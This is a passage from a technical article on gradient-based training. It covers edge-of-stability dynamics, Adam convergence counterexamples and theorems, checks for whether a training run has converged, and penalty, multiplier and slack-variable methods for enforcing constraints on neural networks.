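3. The sharpness then drops below 200 and the bounces shrink.
4. The sharpness rises again and the cycle repeats, while the loss falls over the long run.

Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. The descent theorem guarantees no reduction in the loss here, because when the sharpness is 2/η, L is at least 2/η, which makes the factor 1 − Lη/2 zero or negative.

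A simplified version of an example from *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) shows why the weights do not diverge. Take f(x, y) = ½yx² − εy, where ε is a small positive number. The curvature in the x direction is y. Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηy and changes y by η(ε − ½x²). While x is close to zero, y rises slowly. Once y passes 2/η, x changes sign at every step and grows in size. While x² exceeds 2ε, each step lowers y, whatever the sign of x. Once y is back below 2/η, x shrinks until y starts to rise again.

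### What central flows explain

The bouncing path is hard to analyse, so Cohen and colleagues describe its average over time. If the weights alternate between two points on either side of w, the average of the two gradients is approximately the gradient at w plus a term that points towards higher sharpness. Descending along this average therefore also reduces the sharpness. Writing S for the sharpness and σ² now for the average squared size of the bounces, they obtain the central flow,

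dw/dt = −η[∇f(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)].

When the sharpness S is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the equation describes ordinary smooth descent. When S reaches 2/η, σ² takes the value needed to keep S from exceeding it. The flow therefore descends within the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η.

The loss along the central flow falls steadily. The bounces make the measured loss higher by roughly σ²/η, so it can rise even while training makes progress. Cohen and colleagues found that the flow accurately predicts the smoothed loss curves of several practical networks. They also derived flows for RMSProp (Adam without momentum) and found that RMSProp moves towards regions of lower curvature, where it can take larger steps.

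The 2024 derivation was informal and covered only training on the full dataset. Berthier describes a setting in which the central flow appears as a limit. He splits the loss into a steep valley and a gentle slope of strength ε along its floor. As ε shrinks, three timescales separate. Each bounce takes one step, the rise and fall of the sharpness takes about 1/√ε steps, and movement along the valley takes about 1/ε. For ε = 0.0001 these are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. Berthier calls his results conjectures with strong supporting evidence. They assume that the path has a limit and that this limit stays in the stable region. The second assumption fails in the simplified example if x starts at exactly zero, because x then never bounces and nothing stops y from rising past 2/η.

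Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, start from a function of two points,

f(w) + f(v) − ‖w − v‖²/(2η).

This function's stationary points are the points where gradient descent stays put and the pairs of points it alternates between forever. One such pair is 0 and 3.6, where gradient descent got stuck on the two-example problem with step size 0.4. Regis and Chewi derive the central flow from this function, as well as the rod flow, a related, finer-grained flow that retains the rise and fall of the sharpness. They extend both to Adam and AdamW, and in their experiments the flows track the real weights closely.

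Engineers train almost all large networks on small random batches. Nobody has yet derived a central flow for this kind of training, although experiments show similar behaviour. It is also unclear why the sharpness rises. Even if a flow predicts the path correctly, the path may still end far from the lowest loss.

### How Adam can converge to the worst point

Adam keeps two running averages, one of recent gradients (m) and one of their squares (v), and moves each parameter by −ηm/√v. The settings β₁ and β₂, both between 0 and 1, control how slowly older steps lose weight in m and v respectively. At the common values of 0.9 and 0.999, the averages cover roughly the last 10 and the last 1,000 steps.

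The 2015 paper that introduced Adam included a proof of convergence for convex problems. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) showed in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* that the proof was wrong. Their counterexample has a single parameter x between −1 and 1. The loss is Cx, with C greater than 2, at every third step and −x at the other two. With C = 3, the three losses add up to x, so the best point is −1 and the worst is +1.

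Reddi and colleagues set β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²), which is 0.1 here. Once the running average v has settled into its cycle, the moves are as follows:

| Loss at this step | Gradient | √v | Move by Adam | Move by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3 | 2.86 | −1.05η | −3η |
| −x | −1 | 1.31 | +0.76η | +η |
| −x | −1 | 1.04 | +0.97η | +η |
| Total | 1 | | +0.68η | −η |

The large gradient immediately raises v and so shrinks its own step. By the time the small gradients arrive, its contribution to v has mostly decayed, so their steps are barely reduced. Adam therefore drifts to the right and settles at +1. The 2015 proof assumed that the effective step size η/√v never grows, but here it grows after every large gradient.

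Reddi and colleagues proved that for any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, which includes the common values, there is a convex problem on which Adam fails to converge to the optimum. They also ran Adam with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99 on slopes of 1,010 once in every 101 steps and −10 otherwise, and it again ended at the worst point. Their remedy, AMSGrad, divides by the largest v so far, so that the effective step size cannot grow. AMSGrad has a guarantee for convex problems with bounded gradients, but *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) constructs a non-convex problem where it converges to a local maximum.

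Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, extend the counterexample to all values of β₁ and β₂ below 1, and to AdamW and the newer optimiser Muon. The slopes in their example are 2 + δ, −1 and −1, where δ is positive and small enough for the chosen β₁ and β₂. The example also works with the slopes in random order. The average excess loss is 2δ/3 per step. At the default settings of 0.9 and 0.999, their formulas allow a δ of only about 0.00005, so this version of the example proves that Adam fails, but with an average excess loss of less than 0.00004 per step.

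### When Adam does converge

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, noticed that the 2018 theorem fixes β₁ and β₂ first and then constructs a problem on which Adam fails with those settings, whereas engineers start with a problem and tune the settings to it. Even if every setting fails on some problem, there could still be a working setting for each problem.

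Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, give the fuller version of this reply. They assume that:

- every mini-batch loss has an L-Lipschitz gradient, and the total loss has a lower bound;
- the squared mini-batch gradients add up to at most D₁‖∇f‖² + D₀ for some constants D₁ and D₀;
- the step size shrinks as 1/√k over the passes k through the data;
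- β₁ < √β₂, and β₂ exceeds a threshold that depends on the problem.

In the 2022 version, the bound on the smallest gradient is the sum of a term that shrinks as (log T)/√T and a constant term proportional to √D₀. If D₀ is zero, Adam approaches stationary points. This happens only when all the mini-batch gradients vanish at the same point, as they do when a network fits every example perfectly. Otherwise, the theorem guarantees only that Adam reaches a neighbourhood of the stationary points. D₀ is not zero in the two-example problem, because the separate gradients at w = 1.8 are 1.6 and −1.6, which cancel but do not vanish.

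When β₂ is too small, Adam can diverge to infinity on some problems of the same class. The threshold for β₂ is higher for smaller batches, so Zhang and colleagues recommend raising β₂ as the batch size falls. They tried 2,500 combinations of β₁ and β₂ on two standard image datasets, and the training error was about 1.4 times as large where both values were small.

This reply explains why Adam usually works, but it doesn't show that a particular run has converged. The threshold depends on constants that nobody knows for a real network. The theorem also needs a single L for the whole parameter space, and Mu and Klabjan note that network losses don't have one.

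With fixed settings, Adam can also be permanently biased on very simple problems. In *Adam symmetry theorem*, Dereich, Do and colleagues (2026) consider estimating the average of random data that take two values, using squared error as the loss. With suitably shrinking steps, Adam converges to the correct average for every batch size if and only if the data are symmetrically distributed. If the data are 0 with probability 90% and 10 with probability 10%, the average is 1. SGD converges to it but Adam does not, probably because the rare large gradients shrink their own steps, as in the example by Reddi and colleagues.

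The bias is often small. For strongly convex problems on which Adam stays bounded, Dereich and colleagues prove that the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/M for batch size M, and for large batches also in proportion to 1 − β₂. Larger batches and a β₂ close to 1 therefore reduce this error, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' tuning advice.

### Theorems about missing the lowest loss

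The true risk of a network is its expected loss on new data from the same source. Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025) prove in *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* that SGD, Adam and many related methods have a positive probability of never reaching the lowest true risk the network could attain. The theorem covers fully connected networks with random starting weights and an activation function that is constant over some range, such as ReLU. It also requires the average answer to depend on the input, since otherwise a constant prediction would be optimal.

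The proof uses inactive neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative. If this happens for every possible input, the neuron's gradient is also zero, so training never changes it. If a whole layer starts out inactive, no information about the input gets through, so the network can learn only a constant.

The probability of this depends on the network's width and depth. In a fully connected network with two neurons per layer, each layer has four weights and two offsets. If each of these is equally likely to start positive or negative, all six are negative with probability 1/64. The layer is then inactive, because its incoming signals are never negative. With 300 such layers, the chance that at least one is inactive exceeds 99%. With 100 neurons per layer, the same calculation gives a probability below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ for each layer.

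Do and colleagues acknowledge that their general theorem is weak because it doesn't specify how large the probability is. Their second theorem shows that this probability approaches one for sufficiently deep networks. Neither theorem covers the many modern designs with connections that let the signal skip an inactive layer.

*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) proves a related failure for ReLU networks, where Adam and SGD miss the global minimisers. In a theorem of this kind, a run counts as a failure even if its loss is only a millionth above the minimum. The theorem therefore rules out the claim that training finds the best possible network, but it doesn't show that the trained network is bad.

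### Checking a training run

The first check is the gradient, preferably measured on the whole training set or a large fixed sample. A single mini-batch can mislead. At the minimum of the two-example problem, the individual gradients are 1.6 and −1.6, even though their average is zero. In the counterexample by Reddi and colleagues, x settles perfectly at +1, but the average gradient there is 1/3, so the loss falls towards the inside of the interval. Measuring that gradient once would reveal the failure.

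Whether a gradient of 0.1 is small depends on the scale of the parameters and the curvature of the loss. Rewriting the model with w = 10u makes the gradient with respect to u ten times as long without changing the model. On a parabola with curvature s, a gradient g means that the loss is g²/(2s) above the minimum. For g = 0.1 this is 0.000025 if s = 200 but 0.5 if s = 0.01, so the loss can still have far to fall along a nearly flat direction even when the gradient is small. Software can estimate the largest and smallest curvatures without computing the full table of second derivatives. A clearly negative curvature means that the point is not a minimum.

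A false plateau is a stretch where the loss stays flat although lower values are within reach. Different causes respond to different tests:

| Cause | Example | How it shows itself |
|---|---|---|
| Steps too large | The two-example problem with step size 0.4 stays at a loss of 8.5 | The loss falls soon after someone cuts the step size |
| Steps shrunk too early | The same problem, starting with step size 0.1 and halving it after every step, stops at w ≈ 1.28 with a loss of 1.08 | The gradient is still −2.6, and the loss falls again with larger steps |
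| A nearly flat direction | With curvature 100,000 times smaller than in the steepest direction, 3,000 steps of size 1/L cover 3% of the distance | A run ten or a hundred times longer keeps lowering the loss |
| An inactive layer | The network gives the same output for every input | Another random seed reaches a lower loss |
| A saddle or hilltop | 1 + cos w, starting from w = 0 | Some curvature is negative, and a small random push lowers the loss |

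Most large training runs reduce the step size on a schedule, so the loss curve flattens at the end partly because the steps are shrinking. In GPT-3's training, for example, the step size fell gradually to 10% of its initial value. Restarting from the final weights with a larger step size, and then lowering it again, shows whether the loss could have fallen further. The loss may rise at first, so the comparison should wait until the step size is small again.

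At the edge of stability, the loss at a single step includes the effect of the weights bouncing. The loss at the average of the weights over a short stretch of steps is a better measure of progress. If the loss drops when the step size is cut but then goes flat again, the smaller steps may have removed only the bouncing or the noise, and the average weights may hardly have moved.

Runs with different seeds can show that some of them fell short. If four runs end at a loss of 0.20 and one at 0.12, the four did not reach the global minimum. Matching results prove less, because every run may have reached the same bad solution. In the counterexample by Reddi and colleagues, every starting point leads to +1, the worst answer, so runs from a hundred seeds would all end there. It is therefore also worth repeating the run with SGD, a larger batch or a β₂ closer to 1.

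After these checks, a developer might report that the full gradient fell from 12 to 0.03, that a run ten times longer lowered the loss by less than 1%, and that runs with five seeds, three step sizes and two optimisers ended with losses within 2% of each other. These results are good evidence that more training of the same kind would gain little. A single run with a much lower loss would still disprove a claim to have found the minimum.

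## Checking that the trained objective enforces the requirements

A training run can pass every check for convergence and still end at parameters that break a requirement. In the first section, gradient descent converged to w = 1.8, although w was required to be at most 1.5. The usual remedy is to add a term for the requirement to the loss and train as before. Whether this enforces the requirement depends on the form of the term, its weight and the shape of the problem.

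### Penalties and weighted sums

Take the problem of minimising x² subject to x ≥ 1. Without the constraint the minimum is at x = 0, and with it the answer is x = 1. Three common ways of adding the constraint to the loss give different results:

| Term added to x² | Weight r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 4 | r = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic penalty, r·max(0, 1 − x)² | x = 0.5 | x = 0.67 | x = 0.8 | x = 0.99 |
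| Absolute-value penalty, r·max(0, 1 − x) | x = 0.5 | x = 1 | x = 1 | x = 1 |
| Fixed weighted sum, r·(1 − x) | x = 0.5 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 49.5 |

With the quadratic penalty, the slope of the total below x = 1 is 2x − 2r(1 − x), which is zero at x = r/(1 + r), so the result is slightly infeasible for every weight r. Near x = 1 the penalty is almost flat while x² still has a slope of about 2, so a small violation always lowers the total. A larger weight shrinks the violation but makes training harder. The curvature below x = 1 is 2 + 2r, so the step size must stay below 1/(1 + r). Reaching x = 0.999 requires a weight of 999 and a step size below 0.001, and in a network the same small step size would also apply to the flatter directions. Engineers can instead train against a stricter limit. Penalising every x below 1 + 1/r gives exactly x = 1 here, but nobody knows the right margin for a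 network in advance.

The absolute-value penalty has a slope of −r right up to the boundary. Once r is at least 2, this outweighs the slope of x² everywhere below 1, so the minimum is at exactly x = 1. Such a penalty is called exact because its minimiser solves the constrained problem at a finite weight. A run may still stop away from the minimiser, because the penalty has a kink at x = 1. With r = 4 and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent ends up alternating between about 0.89 and 1.11, so every second iterate is infeasible unless the steps shrink.

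Both penalties are zero once x reaches 1. The weighted sum has no max operation, so it keeps rewarding a larger x after the constraint is met. At r = 4 it gives x = 2, which is feasible but has a loss of 4 instead of 1. Only r = 2 gives the right answer, and this is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable loss falls as the limit is relaxed.

The same distinctions hold for neural networks. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026) note in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* that a linear penalty can enforce a constraint exactly if its weight is large enough, while a quadratic penalty generally does so only as its weight goes to infinity. They add that deep learning practitioners largely ignore this difference.

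### When a weighted sum is enough

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that fixed weighted sums are often the wrong default when a requirement must be met. Its criticism excludes penalties that apply only when a requirement is violated, such as the first two in the table.

They also grant that weighted sums can be justified in convex problems. Suppose the loss f and the constraint function g are both convex and the constraint has a multiplier λ. At the constrained solution, ∇f + λ∇g = 0, so the solution is a stationary point of f + λg. This sum is also convex, so the stationary point is a global minimiser.

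The dose example from the first section is convex. At the limit w = 1.5, the gradient of its loss is 5 × 1.5 − 9 = −1.5, so the multiplier for the constraint w − 1.5 ≤ 0 is 1.5, and adding 1.5w to the loss moves the minimum to exactly 1.5. A coefficient of 1 gives w = 1.6 and a dose of 3.2, which is too high. A coefficient of 2 gives w = 1.4, which is safe but raises the original loss from 0.625 at w = 1.5 to 0.8. Finding the right coefficient here required the gradient at the solution, which meant knowing the solution first.

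Even the right coefficient may not determine a unique answer if f is not strictly convex. If f(x) = x and the constraint is x ≥ 1, the correct coefficient is 1. The weighted sum x + (1 − x) equals 1 for every x, so x = −50 minimises it just as x = 1 does.

### A problem that no coefficient solves

Neural network losses are not convex, and Ramirez and colleagues give a small non-convex problem on which every coefficient fails. The problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. Over this range sin x rises and cos x falls, so the best choice is the largest x that the constraint allows. For ε = 0.5, this is π/6, or about 0.524, where cos x is about 0.866.

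The weighted sum is cos x + c·sin x. Its second derivative, −cos x − c·sin x, is negative, so its graph is a single hill and its lowest point is at one of the two ends. The sum equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. The outcome therefore depends only on whether c exceeds 1:

- If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x = 1 is twice the limit.
- If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0. This is feasible, but cos x is 1 instead of 0.866.
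- If c equals 1, the two ends tie.

The correct multiplier is 0.5/√0.75, or about 0.577. With this multiplier, π/6 is a stationary point of the sum, but it is a maximum, so gradient descent moves to 0 if it starts slightly to the left of π/6 and to π/2 if it starts slightly to the right.

The example comes from two blog posts, which explain the failure with a picture. Each x gives a pair of values, (cos x, sin x), and these pairs form a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin. Minimising a weighted sum means sliding a straight line outward from the origin until it first touches this curve, with the coefficient setting the line's tilt. Whatever the tilt, the line touches an end of the curve first. If the curve bulged towards the origin instead, each tilt would touch a different point, and tuning the coefficient would work as engineers expect. *Why are machine learning algorithms hard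 to tune?*, a 2021 post by Korshunova and Jonas Degrave, shows that the same two losses can produce either curve depending on the model. Most real curves mix the two shapes, so a small change in the coefficient can make the result jump. An engineer who sees only the total loss may conclude that the coefficient needs more tuning. Plotting the curve in advance doesn't help, because finding its points means solving the constrained problem.

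This failure comes from using a weighted sum, and not every penalty has it. Adding 2·max(0, sin x − 0.5) to cos x makes π/6 the global minimiser, and gradient descent with shrinking steps converges to it from any starting point below about 1.1. From higher starting points, it converges to π/2, which is infeasible. An exact penalty can therefore have the correct global minimum and still have an infeasible local minimum that gradient descent can converge to.

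### Adjusting the weight during training

A multiplier method changes the coefficient while it trains the model. For the constraint g(x) ≤ ε, each round consists of two updates with their own step sizes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η₁·(g(x) − ε)),

x ← x − η₂·(∇f(x) + λ∇g(x)).

The weight λ usually starts at zero. It rises while x violates the constraint and falls while x satisfies it with a margin. In the dose example, λ stays at zero until w passes 1.5 and then pushes w back. After some overshooting, w and λ both settle at 1.5, without anyone having to know the multiplier in advance. A fixed weighted sum is the special case in which η₁ = 0.

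Ramirez and colleagues found that these plain updates fail on the cosine problem, where x either oscillates around the solution or stops at one end of the interval. For every fixed λ, the function that x descends is shaped like a hill, so near π/6 each step moves x away from the solution, and λ adjusts too late. In a follow-up post, Korshunova compares the multiplier to the energy stored in an oscillating system. The multiplier grows for as long as the constraint is violated and is still large when x becomes feasible again, so it drives x far past the boundary. It then falls to zero, x returns, and the cycle repeats. Korshunova warns that such a run passes close to good solutions, so stopping it at a convenient moment can make the method appear to work.

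Damping stops the oscillation on this problem. The damped update adds ω·(current violation − previous violation) to λ, where ω is a damping coefficient. While the violation is shrinking, this term is negative and pushes λ down. Engineers call this PI control, after a standard industrial controller. With ω = 12, Ramirez and colleagues ran 1,000 steps from x = 0.5 and reached the constrained solution at every limit ε they tested. For ε = 0.5, x ended at 0.524 and λ at 0.577.

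Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain why this works in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*. The augmented Lagrangian method, which dates from 1969, combines a multiplier with a quadratic penalty on violations. For equality constraints h(x) = 0, damped updates produce exactly the same sequence of parameters as single gradient steps on the augmented function, if the penalty's weight equals ω and the starting values match. For inequalities, the sequences differ but the two methods are stable at the same points. In the cosine example, the curvature of the multiplier function at π/6 is −1.155. A quadratic penalty (ω/2)(sin x − 0.5)² adds 0.75ω to that curvature, so the local maximum becomes a local minimum once ω exceeds about 1.54.

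The combination also repairs the quadratic penalty's permanent violation. In the problem of minimising x² subject to x ≥ 1, add λ(1 − x) to the quadratic penalty of weight 9 and minimise fully in each round:

| Round | λ | Resulting x | New λ = λ + 18(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| 3 | 1.98 | 0.999 | 1.998 |

The violation shrinks tenfold each round, even though the weight stays at 9. The plain quadratic penalty needs a weight of 999 to get as close.

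### What the multiplier theorems guarantee

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that, under standard regularity conditions, damped updates are stable at every strict local solution of the constrained problem if ω is large enough and the step sizes are small enough. Under the same conditions, these solutions are the only points where damped updates are stable for all large ω. Plain updates lack this guarantee because they can miss solutions where the multiplier function has a local maximum.

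The result is local, so it covers only runs that come close enough to a solution. In the cosine test with ε = 0.5, x started at 0.5, already close to the solution at 0.524. A run that starts at π/2 stays there, because the slope of sin x is zero at that point and even a very large λ doesn't move x. Ramirez and colleagues recommend watching for a multiplier that never stops growing, since this often means that no solution meets the constraint. At π/2 the multiplier would grow without limit even though some values of x do meet the constraint, so a growing multiplier shows that something is wrong but not that the constraint is impossible to meet.

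The threshold for ω depends on the unknown solution, so engineers have to tune ω. They can't just make it very large, because that makes the problem badly conditioned, as a large quadratic penalty does. The equivalence no longer holds if the engineer takes several parameter steps for each multiplier update or uses second derivatives. In those cases, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian method. That method can still settle at an infeasible point where the squared violation has zero slope. According to Ye, this usually happens when the problem has no feasible solution.

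### Tests of coefficients against multipliers

In their main experiment, Ramirez and colleagues train a linear classifier on 400 points in the plane, split evenly between two classes that a straight line can separate. They constrain the predicted probability of class 0, averaged over all points, to be at least 70%. This conflicts with accuracy because only half the points belong to that class. Each method takes 10,000 gradient steps on the full dataset. They try the same 20 values, from zero to 100, as coefficients for the weighted sum and as step sizes for plain multiplier updates.

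| | Weighted sum, 20 coefficients | Multiplier method, 20 step sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Within one point of 70% | none | 15 |
| Too low | 14, with averages from 50% to 54% | 5, with averages from 50% to 60% |
| Too high | 6, with averages from 75% to 99.5% | none |
| Training accuracy closest to the target | 74%, at an average of 75% | 84%, at an average of 70% |

The six coefficients that overshot met the requirement, which was a minimum of 70%, but they lost accuracy. Five of them reached only about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. Five of the 15 successful multiplier runs ended a few hundredths of a percentage point below 70%, so they would need a small margin if the limit were strict.

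The grid had no coefficients between 1, which gave 54%, and 2.15, which gave 75%. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer sweep might well find one that works. The multiplier ended at 1.83 in 14 of the 15 successful runs and at 1.86 in the other, so an engineer would look near those values, but would know them only after running the multiplier method. The experiment shows that a rough guess at a step size works much more often than a rough guess at a coefficient. It does not rule out solving this task with a coefficient, and a toy problem with two inputs is weak evidence of how often the difference matters in large networks.

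Their second test shows more clearly how much training a search can take. A network that classifies handwritten digits may use at most 50% of its weights. A weighted sum with coefficient 0.001 left 84.5% of the weights active, and one with coefficient 1 left 25.3%. Repeatedly halving the interval between the two coefficients took five more training runs to come within one point of 50%, and the final network was still slightly over the limit, at 50.5%. Accuracy on the training data was at least 99.96% in all seven runs, so the network with 25.3% already met the requirement with almost no loss of training accuracy, and the further runs were useful only for getting close to the limit.

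In timing tests, a multiplier run took about 5% longer than a weighted-sum run on the first task and under 2% longer on a sparsity task. If finding the weighted sum's coefficient takes several runs, the multiplier method usually takes less time overall.

### Objections to using constraints

A designer may prefer smaller weights or smoother outputs without being able to name an unacceptable value. Ramirez and colleagues agree that a weighted sum suits such preferences and that a hard limit would be arbitrary.

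Convenience is a weaker argument for weighted sums than it seems. Defenders point out that one loss goes into the usual software and a little tuning often gives a reasonable balance, but Korshunova needed only six extra lines of code for damped updates. Researchers have also used multiplier methods at a larger scale, for example to limit differences in treatment across 100 sub-groups or unsafe answers from language models. A reasonable balance is good enough for a preference, but for a requirement somebody still has to compare the result with the limit.

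A weighted sum makes it easy to skip comparing the trained objective with the requirements. Suppose a fairness rule allows no gap in error rates between two groups. Lowering the coefficient on the gap penalty from 2 to 1 may open a gap, but in the training records it looks like ordinary tuning. By contrast, anyone who reads the specification can see a change in the limit from 0% to 3%. A developer who uses a weighted sum can remove most of this disadvantage by measuring the gap and publishing it beside the limit.

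The hardest objection is that multiplier runs can oscillate or diverge. When engineers estimate the constraint from small batches, noise keeps the multipliers moving. Damping helps but adds another setting. Ramirez and colleagues reply that the weighted sum is just as noisy and non-convex, and that it only moves the difficulty to choosing the coefficient. Their reply is fair for the final result but not for the training run. The theorems of the previous section still apply with a fixed coefficient, whereas a multiplier changes the loss at every step and can prevent the run from converging.

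Finally, a model that meets a constraint on its training data may violate it on new data. The classifier's average could be 70% on its 400 training points and 66% on the next 400. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that penalties generalise no better. Users of either method therefore need separate data to test whether the model meets the requirement.

### Requirements that hold by construction

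Some requirements need no weight in the objective, because the engineer can build the model so that it cannot violate them. The engineer can do this in several ways, each with a drawback.

Reparameterisation replaces the parameter with a formula whose value always satisfies the constraint. Writing x = 1 + u² guarantees x ≥ 1 for every u, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust u freely. But the formula can create stationary points that the original problem lacks. If the loss is (x − 3)², the best x is 3, with or without the constraint. Substituting for x gives a loss of (u² − 2)², which has zero slope at u = 0, so a run that starts there stays at x = 1 with a loss of 4.

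Projection takes an ordinary step and then moves to the nearest feasible point. In the dose example with step size 0.1, the third step takes w to 1.575, and projection reduces it to 1.5, where w stays. Projection takes little computation for simple limits on parameters, but it is rarely practical for a condition such as the 70% average, because no formula gives the nearest network weights that satisfy it.

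A constrained output layer limits a model's output instead of its parameters. An example is the cap on doses in the second section, min(3, w·x). The cap keeps every dose at or below 3, whereas w ≤ 1.5 allows a dose of 4.5 when x = 3. Training with the cap gives w = 1.5 and a loss of 0.625, compared with 0.82 when the cap is added to the finished model with w = 1.8. More complicated limits may require the layer to solve an optimisation problem every time the network runs, which slows the network down.

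A network's whole architecture can also guarantee a property. For example, if every weight is non-negative and every activation function is increasing, the output cannot fall when an input rises. Such designs exist for only a few properties, mainly monotonicity (never decreasing) and convexity, and they can reduce accuracy. In tests by Wiedemann and colleagues, a network that is convex by design had a training error about 30% higher than an unconstrained network's when both had two inputs, and about 60% higher when both had three. But this loss of accuracy is not inevitable. In their monotonicity test, a network that is monotone by design fitted the data better than any other method that used a standard network and met the constraint in every run.

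### Violations between the checked points

Many requirements must hold for infinitely many inputs, but training can check only a finite number. Suppose that a function must never decrease and that training penalises negative slopes only at x = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the slope is 0.5 + cos(2πx), it equals 1.5 at each of these points, so the penalty is zero. Yet the slope is negative for a third of all x and reaches −0.5 halfway between the points.

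Wiedemann and colleagues observed this in trained networks. They fitted an increasing function to 100 noisy observations, applied the constraint at 200 fixed points, and then measured the slope at 10,000 points. The network used sine activation functions, which let it bend sharply between neighbouring points. With an absolute-value penalty, the violation at the training points vanished or became very small, so a developer who looked only at the penalty would have concluded that the requirement held. But violations persisted between those points, and all ten runs failed the finer check. On average, the slope was negative at 1.6% of the 10,000 points, and the steepest fall in each run averaged 0.38.

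Violations can also return after training has removed them. A penalty has no slope where the constraint holds, so it doesn't stop later steps from crossing back over the boundary to fit the data better. Multipliers have the same weakness because they fall to zero where the constraint holds with a margin. In a control-engineering task with no data to fit, the penalty method reached feasibility within about 2,000 steps and then stopped moving. This supports the explanation that fitting the data causes violations to return.

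To prevent the drift, Wiedemann and colleagues train a second network whose output is always positive and call it a neural slack variable. The loss includes the squared difference between the main network's slope and this output. Because the second network is small, the match is never perfect, and some pull towards a positive slope remains even where the constraint holds. A second network that varies smoothly also discourages sharp dips between the training points. They compared the methods on a standard network with 100 random seeds:

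| Method | Runs with no violation at 10,000 points | Average training error |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute-value penalty | 2 of 100 | 0.092 |
| Plain multipliers | 2 of 100 | 0.091 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 73 of 100 | 0.093 |
| Neural slack variable | 100 of 100 | 0.096 |
| Monotone by design | 100 of 100 | 0.085 |

The penalty method's failures were small here, with the worst negative slope averaging about 0.0003. Every method aimed for a slope of at least 0.000001, and a margin of 0.001 might have prevented failures in many of the penalty runs. Whether such violations matter depends on the use. In models of option prices, which Wiedemann and colleagues study, even a slight inconsistency can imply a riskless profit and disrupt later calculations. On 251 days of Nasdaq-100 option data, their method had no measured violations and a lower error than either the penalty or the augmented Lagrangian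 method. The other two methods violated the constraints at 0.03% to 0.15% of the points.

More inputs make the problem harder, because a fixed number of points covers the space more thinly. When the requirement was convexity and training used 10,000 points per step, the neural slack variable met the requirement in all five runs with two inputs and in three of five with three inputs. With four or five inputs, both it and the penalty failed in every run. The second network also needs to be the right size. Of the widths tried in the control task, only 8, 16 and 32 worked.

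Even 10,000 successful checks do not prove that the constraint holds everywhere, and Wiedemann and colleagues do not claim that they do. A proof also needs a limit on how fast the slope can change. If the slope is at least m at every checked point, the points are a distance h apart and the slope changes at a rate of at most K, then the slope between the points is at least m − Kh/2. For the function with slope 0.5 + cos(2πx), m is 1.5, h is 1 and K is 2π. This gives a lower bound of about −1.6, so the checks do not rule out a negative slope between the points. Checks 0.01 apart would have found the violation directly.

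### Choosing a method and checking the result

The first four steps below follow the decision framework of Ramirez and colleagues, with exact penalties added as an option. The remaining steps cover what a reviewer can check afterwards.

1. Decide whether the quantity is a preference or a requirement. For a preference, a weighted sum is fine. Write a requirement as a limit with a number and a unit.
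2. If a formula, a projection, an output layer or an architecture can guarantee the requirement at an acceptable cost in accuracy, use it. Check that it guarantees the requirement itself and not a weaker version, as w ≤ 1.5 does for doses with x above 2.
3. If the problem is small, consider a dedicated solver such as sequential quadratic programming, which solves a series of simpler constrained problems. It usually needs far fewer steps than gradient methods, but each step is too expensive for a large network.
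4. For a large network, start with plain multiplier updates and add damping if they oscillate. An absolute-value penalty is a reasonable alternative if its weight is large enough and the step size shrinks towards the end.
5. Measure each violation at the final parameters that users will get, not at an average over training or at the best moment of an oscillating run. If the limit is strict, train with a margin larger than the violations that remain.
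6. Adapt the convergence check to the constraint. At the correct answer to the dose problem the gradient of the loss is −1.5, so a small gradient is the wrong test. The sum ∇f + λ∇g should be close to zero, λ should not be negative, and λ should be zero if the limit has room to spare. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which every regular solution satisfies. The hilltop at π/6 satisfies them too, and so can points that are not solutions, so repeat the run from other starting points.
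7. Check the requirement at points that training did not use. For a condition that must hold over a whole region, use a much finer grid and search for the worst point in between.
8. If a developer reports only a penalty weight or a low total loss, ask for the largest violation and the limit it should meet. A total of 0.83 could come from a loss of 0.83 and no violation, or from a loss of 0.03 and a serious one.

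## Comparing the result with established algorithms

A trained model can converge, meet all its requirements and still be a poor choice, because a simpler algorithm may give better answers in less time. Researchers have often compared trained models with simpler algorithms on the maximum independent set problem. The task is to choose as many nodes of a graph as possible without choosing both ends of any edge. The nodes could be radio transmitters, with an edge between any two that would interfere. An independent set is then a group of transmitters that can share one frequency.

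### An exact reformulation

Give each node i a value xᵢ, which is 1 for a chosen node and 0 for the others. With a penalty weight P, the loss is

f(x) = −∑ xᵢ + P·∑ xᵢxⱼ,

where the first sum runs over all nodes and the second over all edges. The loss is therefore minus the number of chosen nodes, plus P for every edge with both ends chosen. Penalties often need a weight that nobody knows in advance, but here any P above 1 is enough.

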